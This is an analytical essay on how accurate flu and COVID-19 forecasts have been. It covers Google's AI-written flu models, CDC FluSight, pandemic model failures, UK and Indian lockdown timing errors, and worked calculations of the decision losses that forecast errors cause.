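Google's model ranked first of the 39 models in the CDC's flu comparison for the 2025–26 season. Google built it with Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which uses a large language model to write scientific software, test it against a score and keep improving the versions that do well. The forecasts came from the program the AI wrote, not from asking a chatbot how many people will be in hospital next week. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a blog post by a developer of flu and COVID-19 models, describes how much time such developers spend testing ideas and comparing methods. ERA automates much of that work.

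The flu result is strong evidence because the forecasts were live, made before anyone knew the outcomes. Google Research (2026) says its team submitted forecasts every week from November 2025 for every US state, up to four weeks ahead. The latest hospital counts were still incomplete when the team submitted each forecast, and the CDC did the final scoring.

Google's earlier COVID-19 result was retrospective: the models ERA wrote matched or beat those of the CDC and leading research groups on a period that had already ended. Such a test is useful for development, but it can overstate the accuracy of a system that tries many programs and keeps the best. Suppose 100 candidate programs are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5%. The best of the 100 will then appear about 12% better than average. Researchers can reduce this effect by holding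 back some data for a final test. A live forecast removes the risk that anyone tuned the program to the answers.

Google has since submitted live COVID-19 forecasts too, and in April 2026 it reported that they ranked at or near the top of a public leaderboard. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs that leaderboard, is a consultant on Google's project. For respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which has no public leaderboard, the company cites only internal analyses. Of the three diseases, flu therefore has the best evidence of forecast accuracy.

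If AI-written models forecast best in one season, that doesn't show they will keep doing so. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seasons of forecasts and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally beat mechanistic and machine-learning models in the older seasons, when teams forecast flu-like illness, but there was no consistent difference in the recent seasons, when they forecast hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to do better. The CDC's ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, was among the top performers every season.

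That makes the ensemble a sensible default for an agency that can't tell in advance which model will be most accurate. In 2023–24, it beat all but one of the 28 models. In 2025–26, it came seventh of 39 and was one of only 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026).

### What the rankings hide

The same ensemble missed the two most important changes of the 2025–26 season, the rise in admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January. Neither its 50% nor its 95% intervals captured them. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December, so the ensemble missed these changes when hospitals most needed a forecast.

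A model can have good average coverage and still miss the weeks when the trend changes. Suppose it issues one forecast a week for 26 weeks, and its 95% intervals contain the outcome in all 24 ordinary weeks but in neither of the two weeks when the trend changes. Its coverage is 24/26, or 92%, which is close to the intended 95%. In the 2023–24 season, coverage across the FluSight models was lowest on 30 December, at the peak.

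CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) gave a forecast of 4,100 to 24,000 admissions for the week ending 28 February, with the upper end almost six times the lower. It warned users that forecasts had been less accurate when admissions were changing rapidly. In 26 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week, which could also have made the forecasts less reliable.

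The range is just as wide this season. Hospitals admitted 13,682 flu patients in the week ending 21 November 2026, and the CDC's forecast for the week ending 12 December is 10,900 to 41,400, according to International Business Times' *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations Jump*. That range runs from a 20% fall to a tripling. A hospital could reasonably use the forecast to put extra staff on standby, which costs little if admissions fall, but it is a much weaker basis for cancelling three weeks of operations.

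European forecasts have tended to err in the other direction, with intervals that are too narrow. RespiCast is a forecasting hub that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers two winters of its forecasts of flu-like illness and respiratory infections in 26 countries. The ensemble beat the no-change baseline and the individual models in most countries. Its intervals were broadly reliable but generally too narrow, and more so in some countries than others. A national agency should therefore check the coverage for its own country before relying on the European average.

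In a retrospective test in Germany, Wolffram and colleagues found better coverage, mostly between 90% and 95%, for three models of hospital admissions, including a neural network. The models needed wide intervals around the peak weeks to reach that coverage, and they still forecast the season's unusual double peak poorly. When the team split the forecasts by age group, coverage fell to around 80% for some of the models, although the ensemble's coverage remained good. Someone planning beds for a children's hospital therefore needs to know a model's coverage for children, since its overall coverage may be higher.

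### The CDC's seasonal outlook

Forecasts for a whole season are much less precise. In August 2025, the CDC predicted that the combined peak of COVID-19, flu and RSV hospitalisations would probably be within 20% of the previous season's. This was correct. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* shows that the peak fell 15%, from 19.5 weekly hospitalisations per 100,000 people to 16.6.

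However, "similar to last season" is a no-change forecast, so this success does not show that the experts or models improved on the baseline. The forecast for the total was also right despite a large error in the COVID-19 forecast. The CDC had expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to the previous season's or higher, and in December it again said the peak would be similar. The actual peak was 2.0 per 100,000, less than half the previous season's 4.2. The CDC's scenario projections also overestimated the peak, although their median date for it was only about a week late.

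The agency also judged its RSV prediction generously. It had expected a peak within 20% of the previous one and counted an "approximately 20%" fall as consistent with that. The published rates fell from 3.9 to 3.0, a drop of 23%. The difference hardly matters for public health, but it shows why an agency should write down how accurate a forecast must be before the season starts and have someone else judge the result.

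### The record from COVID-19

The early pandemic forecasts were much worse. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) examined how well four US models, all conventional statistical and epidemic models, predicted daily deaths in New York State from late March to early June 2020. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the death count in the data source used to train that model.

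Landing within 10% of the daily death count is a strict test, because daily deaths vary by chance. If the true average were 100 deaths a day, a perfect model would pass only about 70% of the time. But chance alone cannot explain a pass rate of 10%. Poor data may explain more of the shortfall. The models used three sources for New York's deaths, which disagreed substantially, and one of them showed a negative number of deaths on 19 April after a correction.

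The most influential of the four came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and was cited at White House press conferences. In its first week, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals, when about 5% should have. A revision in early April made the intervals so wide that some ran from roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day, yet 26% of outcomes still fell outside them. Another revision in May narrowed the intervals, and the share outside rose to 47.4%. In the first and last versions, the intervals missed more often for one-day forecasts than for seven-day forecasts. Tomorrow should be easier to predict than next week, so this suggests that the model was calculating its uncertainty wrongly.

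The IHME model also predicted how many intensive care beds New York would need. The forecasts it made from 25 to 31 March for 1 April were far too high, and the true figure lay outside every interval, even though each was 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April the forecasts were too low, and late that month the model predicted that no beds would be in use by mid-May. Its central forecasts began to match the true figures only in early May, when the wave was already receding.

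Of the four, the Los Alamos National Laboratory's model came closest to its stated coverage, but the laboratory published its first forecast on 16 April, too late for the main decisions. In a new epidemic, officials generally have to make their biggest decisions before any model has an accuracy record.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts from many teams in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that an ensemble of these gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. About two thirds of the 27 individual models evaluated beat a no-change baseline. Forecasts 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as those one week ahead.

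Cases were harder to predict than deaths. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024), Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline, and ensembles again did best. But during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals that an official might have relied on contained the actual case count less than half the time.

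Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, and many have already tested positive, so recent case counts help predict deaths. Case forecasts have no comparably good early signal. An agency that needs reliable numbers should therefore prefer to forecast something that happens late in the illness, although this leaves less time to act.

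### Why errors concentrate at turning points

Suppose weekly admissions are 1,000 and have been growing by 40% a week. A model that extends this trend predicts 2,744 admissions in three weeks. If growth slows to 30% a week, the true figure is 2,197 and the forecast is 25% too high. If admissions instead start falling by 10% a week, the true figure is 729 and the forecast is almost four times that. A baseline that assumes no change predicts 1,000, which is much closer. During steady growth, however, the model does well and the baseline is far too low.

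The turning point is also hard to detect when it happens. Because of the delays between infection, hospital admission and reporting, the latest data may still show growth more than a week after infections have peaked. All the models in an ensemble use the same delayed data, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and averaging does not cancel them out.

In principle, a mechanistic model could predict when an epidemic will peak by calculating when susceptible people will run short, but the calculation requires an estimate of how many people are already immune. Take a disease with an R0 of 3, where confirmed cases so far equal 10% of the population. If testing found one infection in three, 30% of people are immune and R is 2.1, so the epidemic has a long way to grow. If testing found one in six, the same case count means 60% are immune and R is 1.2, so infections are close to their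 peak.

Distribution shift, in which new data stops resembling the data a model learned from, makes this worse. Shemetov and Weber list changing strains, vaccination rates, travel and superspreading events among the main difficulties of their work. Within a few weeks, a new variant can raise β, reduce the protection from past infection and change the share of patients who need a hospital. A machine-learning model trained on two flu seasons has no examples of most of these changes. A mechanistic model can represent them, but someone has to notice the change and update the parameters.

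Some errors are also biased in one direction. In *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that the University of Texas's modelling group issued for the Austin area on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. The model, an elaborate variant of SEIR, predicted too many hospital and intensive care patients, particularly 15 to 20 days ahead and while the numbers were rising. The bias was weaker for deaths. An agency that finds a consistent bias can partly correct for it, but the correction may fail in the next wave if the cause of the bias changes.

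### Ioannidis and Taleb on whether forecasting failed

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2022), John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that forecasts failed in 2020 because of poor data, wrong assumptions, models whose results changed greatly with small changes in their inputs, groupthink and selective reporting. They also argued that models should have to be shown to work in practice, because they had helped to justify lockdowns, which have severe harms of their own. All three also worked on the New York evaluation, so the two papers should not be counted as independent assessments.

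Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* (2022) that accuracy was the wrong test. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for most of the total harm. Suppose 99 of every 100 new outbreaks kill 1,000 people each and one kills 10 million. A forecaster who always predicts 1,000 deaths would be right 99% of the time but dangerous to rely on, because the average outbreak kills about 101,000. On this view, officials facing a new virus that spreads exponentially should act early to rule out the extreme outcome, whatever the central forecast is, because early action costs much less than late action.

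Both sides wanted forecasters to give full distributions instead of single numbers, but they disagree about how far uncertainty justifies precaution. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that the harms of a lockdown can be extreme too, so a decision that considers only the worst case of the disease is lopsided. Taleb and colleagues answer that the two risks differ in kind, because infections multiply and economic losses mostly don't.

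Taleb's side has the better argument about the first weeks of a new pandemic, because there is no track record to consult and the worst case matters more than the most likely one. But the argument only supports early precaution in general. Officials can't use it to decide how long to keep schools closed or how many beds to set aside next week, and by then they have past forecasts to check. It also doesn't justify relying on the IHME model, whose 95% intervals should have contained nearly all outcomes but missed nearly half. For routine weekly decisions, Ioannidis and colleagues are right to demand a record of tested accuracy.

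### Forecasts that change what they predict

A warning can be accurate when a modeller issues it and look wrong later because people acted on it. In the invented region, the projected peak of 900 patients would look far too high if officials closed restaurants because of it and the peak was 450. The same can happen to the death toll that Imperial College's Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues, projected if no action were taken.

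A reassuring forecast can defeat itself too. People who hear that the wave is over may start meeting again and cause another one.

This may explain some of the bias in Austin, where the university's forecasts influenced the area's staged restrictions, according to Sudhakar and colleagues. They attribute the overprediction to the model's structure. But if a high forecast led to restrictions or frightened people into staying at home, the later numbers would have fallen below it even if the model had correctly predicted what would have happened otherwise. The forecast errors alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

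The difficulty for an auditor is that "the warning worked" is available as an excuse for every forecast that was too high. Several things can still be scored:

- **The first days.** Because of the delay between infection and hospital, a new restriction has little effect on admissions over the following week, and a large error in that week is mostly the model's own. The IHME forecasts of New York's intensive care use on 1 April fail this test, because IHME made them no more than seven days ahead.
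- **The scenario that happened.** If the model also projected 450 patients with restaurants closed, the auditor can compare that figure with the outcome. When no published scenario matches what the government did, the modellers can rerun the archived model with the actual restrictions and without changing anything else.
- **The parts that policy doesn't change much.** If 40 patients a day enter intensive care and stay for ten days, they occupy 400 beds. A model that assumes 15 days will predict 600, and hospital records will expose the mistake with or without a lockdown.
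- **Places that responded differently.** If two similar regions received the same warning and only one acted, the other is a rough guide to what would have happened. It is only rough, since people may have changed their behaviour in both.

These tests can show whether the model that produced the forecast was credible, but they cannot prove that 900 people would have needed beds.

### Setting a pass mark before using the forecast

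Chin and colleagues recommend that models pass real-time tests, specified in advance as in a clinical trial, before officials see the models' results. Waiting for these tests could delay useful advice in a new epidemic, so an agency might release early forecasts and state clearly that they have no track record yet. An agency buying a system for routine use has no good reason to skip the tests.

How accurate a forecast needs to be should depend on the decision it informs. The invented region has 500 beds, and its model predicts 490 patients, with a 95% interval of 430 to 560. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of needing more than 500 beds is close to 40%. Officials can't tell from this forecast whether the region will run out of beds, even though the forecast's typical error is only a few per cent. If the model predicted 350 patients with the same spread, the chance would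 be negligible, and officials could safely act on the forecast.

A commissioning agency could therefore require a vendor to show, using live forecasts or data archived at the time, that the system beats the no-change baseline in the agency's area and as many weeks ahead as the decision requires. It should also ask for separate scores for the weeks when the trend turned, and how often the system gave a low probability of exceeding capacity shortly before hospitals exceeded it. That last test matters most for a region with 500 beds, and a model that ranks first nationally may still fail it.

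## Calculating how forecast errors mistime lockdowns

If officials want to use a lockdown to keep intensive care within capacity, they have to start it early enough to stop growth in demand before the beds run out. A forecast error makes them misjudge this deadline. The calculation can show the consequences of getting the date wrong, but not whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its harms.

### The last safe day

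Take a region with 1,000 intensive care beds, where COVID-19 patients occupy 50. Because of the delay between infection and intensive care, a lockdown there takes 14 days to stop growth in occupancy. The time left to act is

days left = doubling time × log₂(beds ÷ patients) − delay

Occupancy has to double 4.3 times to get from 50 to 1,000 beds. If it doubles every five days, the beds are full in 21.6 days and officials have 7.6 days to act. If it doubles every three days, the beds are full in 13 days and officials are already a day late.

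Suppose officials believe the doubling time is five days when it is three. They lock down after 7.6 days, occupancy grows for another 14 days, and demand reaches 50 × 2^(21.6/3), or about 7,400 beds. The table gives all four combinations.

| True doubling time | Officials believe | Lockdown starts | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 days | Day 7.6 | 1,000 beds |
| 3 days | 5 days | Day 7.6 | 7,400 beds |
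| 3 days | 3 days | Immediately | 1,270 beds |
| 5 days | 3 days | Immediately | 350 beds |

A region with a three-day doubling time would be 270 beds short even if it acted on the right figure. The other 6,100 beds of the shortfall are the decision loss, meaning the extra harm from acting on the forecast instead of the truth. A real region would probably peak lower, because growth slows gradually and people stay home when they hear that hospitals are full.

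Errors in the other inputs do less damage than an error in the doubling time, which compounds with every doubling. Suppose the doubling time really is five days and officials lock down on day 7.6, but there were 100 patients at the start instead of 50. Demand then peaks at 2,000. If the count was right but the lockdown takes 21 days to work instead of 14, demand peaks at about 2,600.

The error also shows up quickly. After three days, officials who expected 76 patients would find 100, a gap too large to confidently attribute to chance. If they locked down that day, demand would peak at about 2,500, compared with about 4,000 if they waited two more days to be sure.

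### Starting a week too early

In the last row of the table, officials believe the epidemic is growing faster than it is. They lock down 7.6 days before they need to, and 650 beds stay empty. The harm from this mistake depends on what ends the lockdown.

If the lockdown ends on a fixed date, such as the arrival of a vaccine, the region has 7.6 more days of restrictions. Bar-On, Baron and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19*, assumed that 35% of workers cannot work during a full lockdown. At that rate, by starting early the region loses 2.7 days of its entire output, or about 0.7% of a year's output, and a week of school, but fewer people fall ill.

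If officials instead lift the lockdown when occupancy is back to 50, starting early makes it shorter. Suppose occupancy halves every 14 days once growth has stopped. It then takes 39 days to fall to 50 from a peak of 350, and 60 days from a peak of 1,000. In total, the early lockdown lasts 53 days and the perfectly timed one about 75, a difference of about three weeks. This comparison assumes the epidemic would have kept growing without a lockdown. If it was about to peak anyway, no lockdown was needed to protect the beds.

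The third possibility is that the public will tolerate only a certain number of weeks of lockdown. An early start then uses up some of those weeks while few people are infected, and the epidemic returns when the weeks run out.

### Why the ideal date is a dangerous target

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) studied that third case in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*. They used an SEIR model without the exposed group, with an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days, and assumed the government could intervene once, for 28 days, to make the peak as low as possible. They proved that the best plan has two phases. The government first holds R at exactly 1, so that infections stay level while the number of susceptible people falls, and then stops all transmission for the remaining days. This cuts the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%.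 A constant restriction does almost as well and is much easier to carry out.

If the same intervention starts a week late, it barely lowers the peak. If it starts a week early, it leaves many people susceptible when it ends, and a large second wave follows. Starting early is less harmful because the second wave grows more slowly than the first and comes later, when hospitals have had time to prepare and officials can still change course.

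The plan is fragile because it relies on infection to build immunity. The government has to let infections grow before it acts, so the ideal start comes when they are rising fast. With these parameters, infections grow up to 2.7-fold in a week. Morris and colleagues found that timing errors were much less harmful when a mild restriction that lowered R0 by a quarter was kept in place throughout. The restriction reduces weekly growth to at most 1.9-fold, so infections grow less if officials act a week late.

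Unlike a real government, the simulated one knows the state of the epidemic perfectly and can set transmission to any level. But a real government can extend a lockdown or impose another one.

Bar-On and colleagues studied timing errors that come from the model itself. A simulated planner chooses the start and end of one lockdown, weighing lost output against deaths over the 540 days until a vaccine arrives. The disease always follows an SEIR model in which people are exposed for three days and infectious for four, but the planner may assume otherwise.

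| Planner's model | Doubling time in that model | Chosen lockdown | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.9 days | Day 37 to 84 | 4,335 |
| Infectious for 18 days, no exposed stage | 8.3 days | Day 0 to 14 | 7,421 |
| Infectious for 7 days, no exposed stage | 3.2 days | Day 30 to 91 | 5,895 |

The 18-day version was common in economics papers. Economists had used the average time from infection to death as the infectious period, which made the disease look slow. A planner who believes this locks down immediately and far too briefly. Infections surge after the lockdown ends, and deaths are 71% higher than with the correct model. A planner who believes the disease is slightly faster than it is starts the lockdown a week early and ends it a week late. That suppresses the first wave so well that the second needs almost three times the available intensive care beds, and deaths are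 36% higher than with the correct model.

All three models had an R0 of 2.5. An agency that checked only the reproduction number would have approved them all.

The planner may lock down only once and must stand by while the second wave overwhelms the hospitals, so the 36% should not be taken as the harm caution would cause in a real epidemic. Bar-On and colleagues note that the United States had recorded about 1,640 deaths per million by March 2021, well below even the best simulated result. They attribute this partly to the shorter period and partly to longer lockdowns than their planner chose.

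### Britain's doubling time in March 2020

Governments have made timing errors of this kind with conventional epidemic models. None of the three cases that follow involved AI.

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the British government in the weeks before the first lockdown. On 13 March 2020, it concluded that its modellers had been receiving data five to seven days late and that the country had more cases than it had thought (*SAGE 15 minutes* (2020)). If cases double every five days, this delay hides about 50% to 62% of them. If they double every three days, it hides about 69% to 80%. SAGE revised its estimate to place the country further along the epidemic curve, but kept broadly the same trajectory and time to peak.

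Three days later, the group estimated that cases might be doubling every five to six days, according to *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020). On 18 March, it still considered five to seven days reasonable. The minutes of that meeting, *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), also record the view that British cases were growing at broadly the same rate as Italy's. The two statements conflict, because Pellis and colleagues found that Italian hospital and intensive care admissions had been doubling every two to three days before restrictions.

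The estimate then fell quickly. On 20 March, SAGE's modelling subgroup put the doubling time of intensive care cases at three to five days (SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020)). On 23 March, the day the government announced the lockdown, SAGE put it at three to four days and raised its estimate of the reproduction number to between 2.6 and 2.8 (*SAGE 18 minutes* (2020)).

Some researchers had the faster figure earlier. *Epidemic interventions*, a later review of the mathematics, reports that Imperial College's model used a doubling time of five days while a group in Manchester argued that European epidemics were doubling in about three. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, gave the journalist Robert Peston a new baseline of 4.3 days on 17 March (Peston, 2020, *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*).

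Between 16 and 23 March, cases would have grown 2.4-fold if they doubled every five and a half days, but fivefold if they doubled every three days.

It is much harder to say how many days of delay the error caused. On 16 March, SAGE still believed the slower doubling time, but it advised more social distancing "as soon as possible" because it now had figures for the health service's critical care capacity. Two days later it supported closing schools nationally. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that models had not played a big part in moving the government towards lockdown, Simmons reported in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models*. A slow doubling time makes waiting look safer, and it probably did here, but the minutes don't show that anyone waited because of it.

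On 20 March, the modelling subgroup expected London to exceed its intensive care capacity by the end of the month even if new measures began that day, because they would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. It also could not rule out that infections caught in hospitals explained part of the fast growth, in which case a lockdown would have slowed it less.

### The projection of 4,000 deaths a day

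On 31 October 2020, the government announced a second lockdown for England at a televised press conference. One slide showed a projection by Public Health England and the University of Cambridge in which deaths exceeded 4,000 a day.

Modellers had drawn up the projection on 9 October, three weeks before it was shown, as a reasonable worst case that assumed no change in policy or behaviour, according to Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?*. It had deaths reaching about 1,000 a day by 1 November. The Spectator's Ross Clark reported that two academics, Daniel Howdon and Carl Heneghan, compared it with the published counts and found an average of 214 deaths a day over the previous week. Some of the gap may have come from restrictions or caution after 9 October, which would be a good reason not to show the projection at the end of the month.

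Another slide, which projected daily deaths in England up to 8 December, had a different fault. The government later cut the top of the projected range from more than 1,400 deaths a day to about 1,000, but the central projection of just under 800 did not change (AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020)). Downing Street said that the intervals had been plotted wrongly but the underlying analysis was sound. It said that without action, hospital admissions and deaths would pass their first-wave peaks within weeks (The Independent's *Coronavirus*).

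The two slides implied very different dates for reaching 1,000 deaths a day. Growth from 214 deaths a day to 800 by 8 December means a doubling time of about 19 days, and at that pace deaths would reach 1,000 a day in mid-December. In the October scenario, they reached that level on 1 November. Someone who believed that scenario would have thought the epidemic was six weeks further along than it was.

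The case for locking down in early November therefore had to rest on the central projection. Projected deaths were close to the first-wave peak by mid-December, which could support acting soon because a lockdown takes time to reduce deaths. The strength of that case depends on the lockdown's harms and on what milder measures would have achieved, and neither slide covered these.

Outsiders found the error by comparing one predicted number with one published number, which anyone preparing the slides could also have done. The outsiders had less information than they should have, because the government did not publish the data behind the decision for several days. In evidence to the Inquiry, Humpherson (2023), who directs Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised that delay. He also pointed out that his office has no formal role in auditing models or judging their predictions. An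 agency that uses projections in public has to assign someone to do these checks.

### India's second wave

The Indian government's panel of modellers erred in the other direction. In October 2020, it concluded that India's epidemic was past its peak. In late February 2021, panel member Manindra Agrawal said that its SUTRA model suggested about 500,000 more cases over the next ten weeks (The Wire's *Official Covid projections were toppled by virus variants*). That is around 7,000 a day.

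When a senior official asked the panel for its view on 2 April, it predicted that the new wave would peak by the third week of the month at about 100,000 cases a day (Udayavani's *Could not predict exact nature of 2nd wave*). Daily cases later exceeded three times that number, according to IndBiz's *Indian scientists explain limitations of mathematical model to predict trajectory of Covid-19* (2021), from an Indian government website. At that rate, India recorded 500,000 cases, the number in the February forecast, in less than two days.

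Underestimating a peak can be worse than underestimating the speed of growth, because officials may then set no deadline for a lockdown. If the region with 1,000 beds expects a peak of 900 patients, its officials have no reason to plan a lockdown or find more beds. If the true peak is three times as high, the region will need 2,700 beds.

The panel blamed rapid changes in the virus, but Gautam Menon, an Ashoka University professor who models epidemics, argued in Down To Earth's *'SUTRA modellers' claim of India reaching herd immunity last September was wrong'* that the modellers had underrated epidemiology as a field. Both explanations can be true, because a model that counts too many people as immune will predict a low, early peak, and a new variant that can reinfect people makes the error larger. The Wire reported that a separate panel of genome scientists had warned about the variants.

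India's lack of preparation had other causes besides the forecast. The Institute of Development Studies' *Indian government failed to prepare for deadly second Covid wave* (2021) pointed to warnings of rising infections in February, mass gatherings that the government allowed anyway, and long-standing weaknesses in the health system. The official request on 2 April also came late, so even a perfect answer that day would have left only a few weeks to act.

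### The dispute over Report 9

Imperial College's Report 9 appeared on 16 March 2020, the day SAGE called for more distancing. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. It projected about 250,000 deaths, and intensive care demand far above capacity, under a policy of isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing older people. It concluded that only much stronger measures could keep hospitals within capacity. Critics have particularly attacked its assumptions that people would not change their behaviour unless the government told them to and that everyone was susceptible.

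The behavioural assumption greatly affects timing. Bar-On and colleagues cite estimates that R in the United States fell from about 2.5 to 1.5 within eight days in March 2020, when lockdowns were only beginning, and they attribute most of the fall to people's own caution. With their periods of three days exposed and four days infectious, the doubling time in the SEIR formula rises from about 4 days to 11. In the region with 50 patients and 1,000 beds, officials would then have 33 days to act instead of 4. The beds would still run out eventually, because R is above 1, but a month is long enough to gather better data or try milder measures.

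Those American estimates are uncertain. They rely on values of R inferred from deaths, which lag infections by weeks, and another dataset that Bar-On and colleagues used gave a decline lasting 19 days. Early closures may also have caused some of the fall.

Report 9's defenders reply that the figure of 510,000 deaths was a scenario projection, not a forecast. Report 9 itself called the absence of any controls or changes in behaviour unlikely. This is a fair defence of the modellers, but not of anyone who quoted the number as a prediction. It also doesn't settle how many of the 250,000 deaths projected under the milder policy would have occurred if people had been more cautious than the policy required.

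The assumption about susceptibility matters less for timing than the heated debate over it suggests. Suppose 30% of people had already been immune, through undetected infection or exposure to related viruses. With fewer people to infect, the modellers would have needed an R0 of about 3.4 instead of 2.4 to match the growth in the data. In a simple model, total deaths then fall by about 30%, to some 360,000, but the doubling time and the deadline stay the same. Assuming too much immunity is also dangerous, as the Indian panel found.

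Report 9's doubling time of five days made the epidemic look slower than it was. The report's critics usually allege errors in the opposite direction. A model can therefore exaggerate the eventual number of deaths and still leave officials with too little sense of urgency in the first weeks.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry, a public investigation chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. It concluded that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that cases were several times higher than previously estimated, and that the mandatory lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*). It also rejected the criticism that the four UK governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, finding that they had no choice by then, but only because of their own earlier failures.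 It found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner.

The Inquiry also criticised the scientists. According to the BBC's Hugh Pym, it found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that experts did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading.

The Inquiry's most quoted finding was that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" this. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Imperial researchers. Heneghan and his colleague Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

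In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation agreed in part. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* found that the Inquiry's wording overstated the certainty of the figure, but did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. The regulator had also asked Ferguson and learned that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He maintained that the point about voluntary measures did not change the position, because the finding on timing rested on all the evidence rather than one model.

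He is right that the finding doesn't depend on the number, but the regulator's second point matters more than he allows. The 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths that would have been prevented by moving the whole sequence of measures a week earlier. It can't show how many deaths an earlier mandatory lockdown alone would have prevented, or whether earlier voluntary measures would have been enough. The Inquiry left open whether voluntary measures would have been enough, and people who disagree about lockdowns need evidence on that question most.

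The evidence that acting a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure. If infections double every three days, starting every measure a week sooner cuts infections by 80%, so 48% is not an extreme estimate. A rough comparison comes from blood tests in New York, where the share of residents with antibodies rose from 2.2% to 10.1% in one week. Bar-On and colleagues calculated that a stay-at-home order a week earlier would have saved about 6,000 lives. Their calculation optimistically assumes, in effect, that the order would have prevented nearly all of that week's infections. None of these estimates counts the harms of an additional week of restrictions, or the benefits if the lockdown had then ended sooner.

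### Finding the same error in an AI forecast

A neural network may not contain a doubling time that an auditor can look up. The auditor can work one out from the forecast, and from then on the steps are the same as for a conventional model:

1. Write down the date of the latest data and the date of the run. If the forecast is more than a few days old, compare it with what has happened since before showing it to anyone.
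2. Calculate the implied doubling time. If 50 patients today become 132 in seven days, it is 7 ÷ log₂(132/50), or five days.
3. Do the same for the recent past. If there were 10 patients a week ago, occupancy has been doubling every three days, and someone should explain why it is about to slow down.
4. Calculate the days left with the forecast's doubling time and with the fastest one that the data allow. Officials should see both. In the example, these are 7.6 days and one day too late.
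5. Set a figure in advance that would reopen the decision. Halfway between the two forecasts for day three is 88 patients.
6. Ask what the forecast assumes about behaviour and immunity. The developers of a machine-learning model trained on past waves may not be able to say.

An optimiser or a language-model agent may output only a recommended lockdown date, with no forecast to check. The auditor can put that date into a separate simulator and vary the exposed and infectious periods, as Bar-On and colleagues did. If a plausible change of a day or two in either period turns a good date into a disastrous one, officials should treat the date as a guess.

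## Calculating how forecast errors misdirect beds, vaccines and tests

When officials divide a fixed supply between regions, the right split depends on each region's need relative to the others'. A forecast that doubles every region's need can still produce that split, while a more accurate forecast can send equipment to the wrong place if it gets the regions' relative needs wrong.

### Two forecasts for 100 ventilators

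Suppose two regions share 100 ventilators. Region A will need 50 and region B will need 90, so at least 40 patients will go without one whatever officials do. Officials don't know these figures, so they divide the ventilators in proportion to forecast need.

One model predicts that A will need 80 ventilators and B will need 40. The actual needs are 50 and 90, so the model is wrong by 30 and 50, a total error of 80. Based on its forecast, A gets 67 of the 100 available ventilators and B gets 33. Seventeen ventilators sit idle in A while 57 patients in B go without, 17 more than if all 100 ventilators had been used.

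Another model predicts 100 patients in region A and 180 in region B, a total error of 140. Both predictions are double the true number, so the error cancels out when officials divide the supply. A gets 36 ventilators and B gets 64. All of them are used, and 40 patients go without, the same number as with a perfect forecast.

Those 17 extra patients are the decision loss. If region i receives xᵢ ventilators and needs yᵢ, and there are K ventilators in total,

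decision loss = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σyᵢ − K)

The first term counts everyone who goes without. The second subtracts the patients whom no division could have helped.

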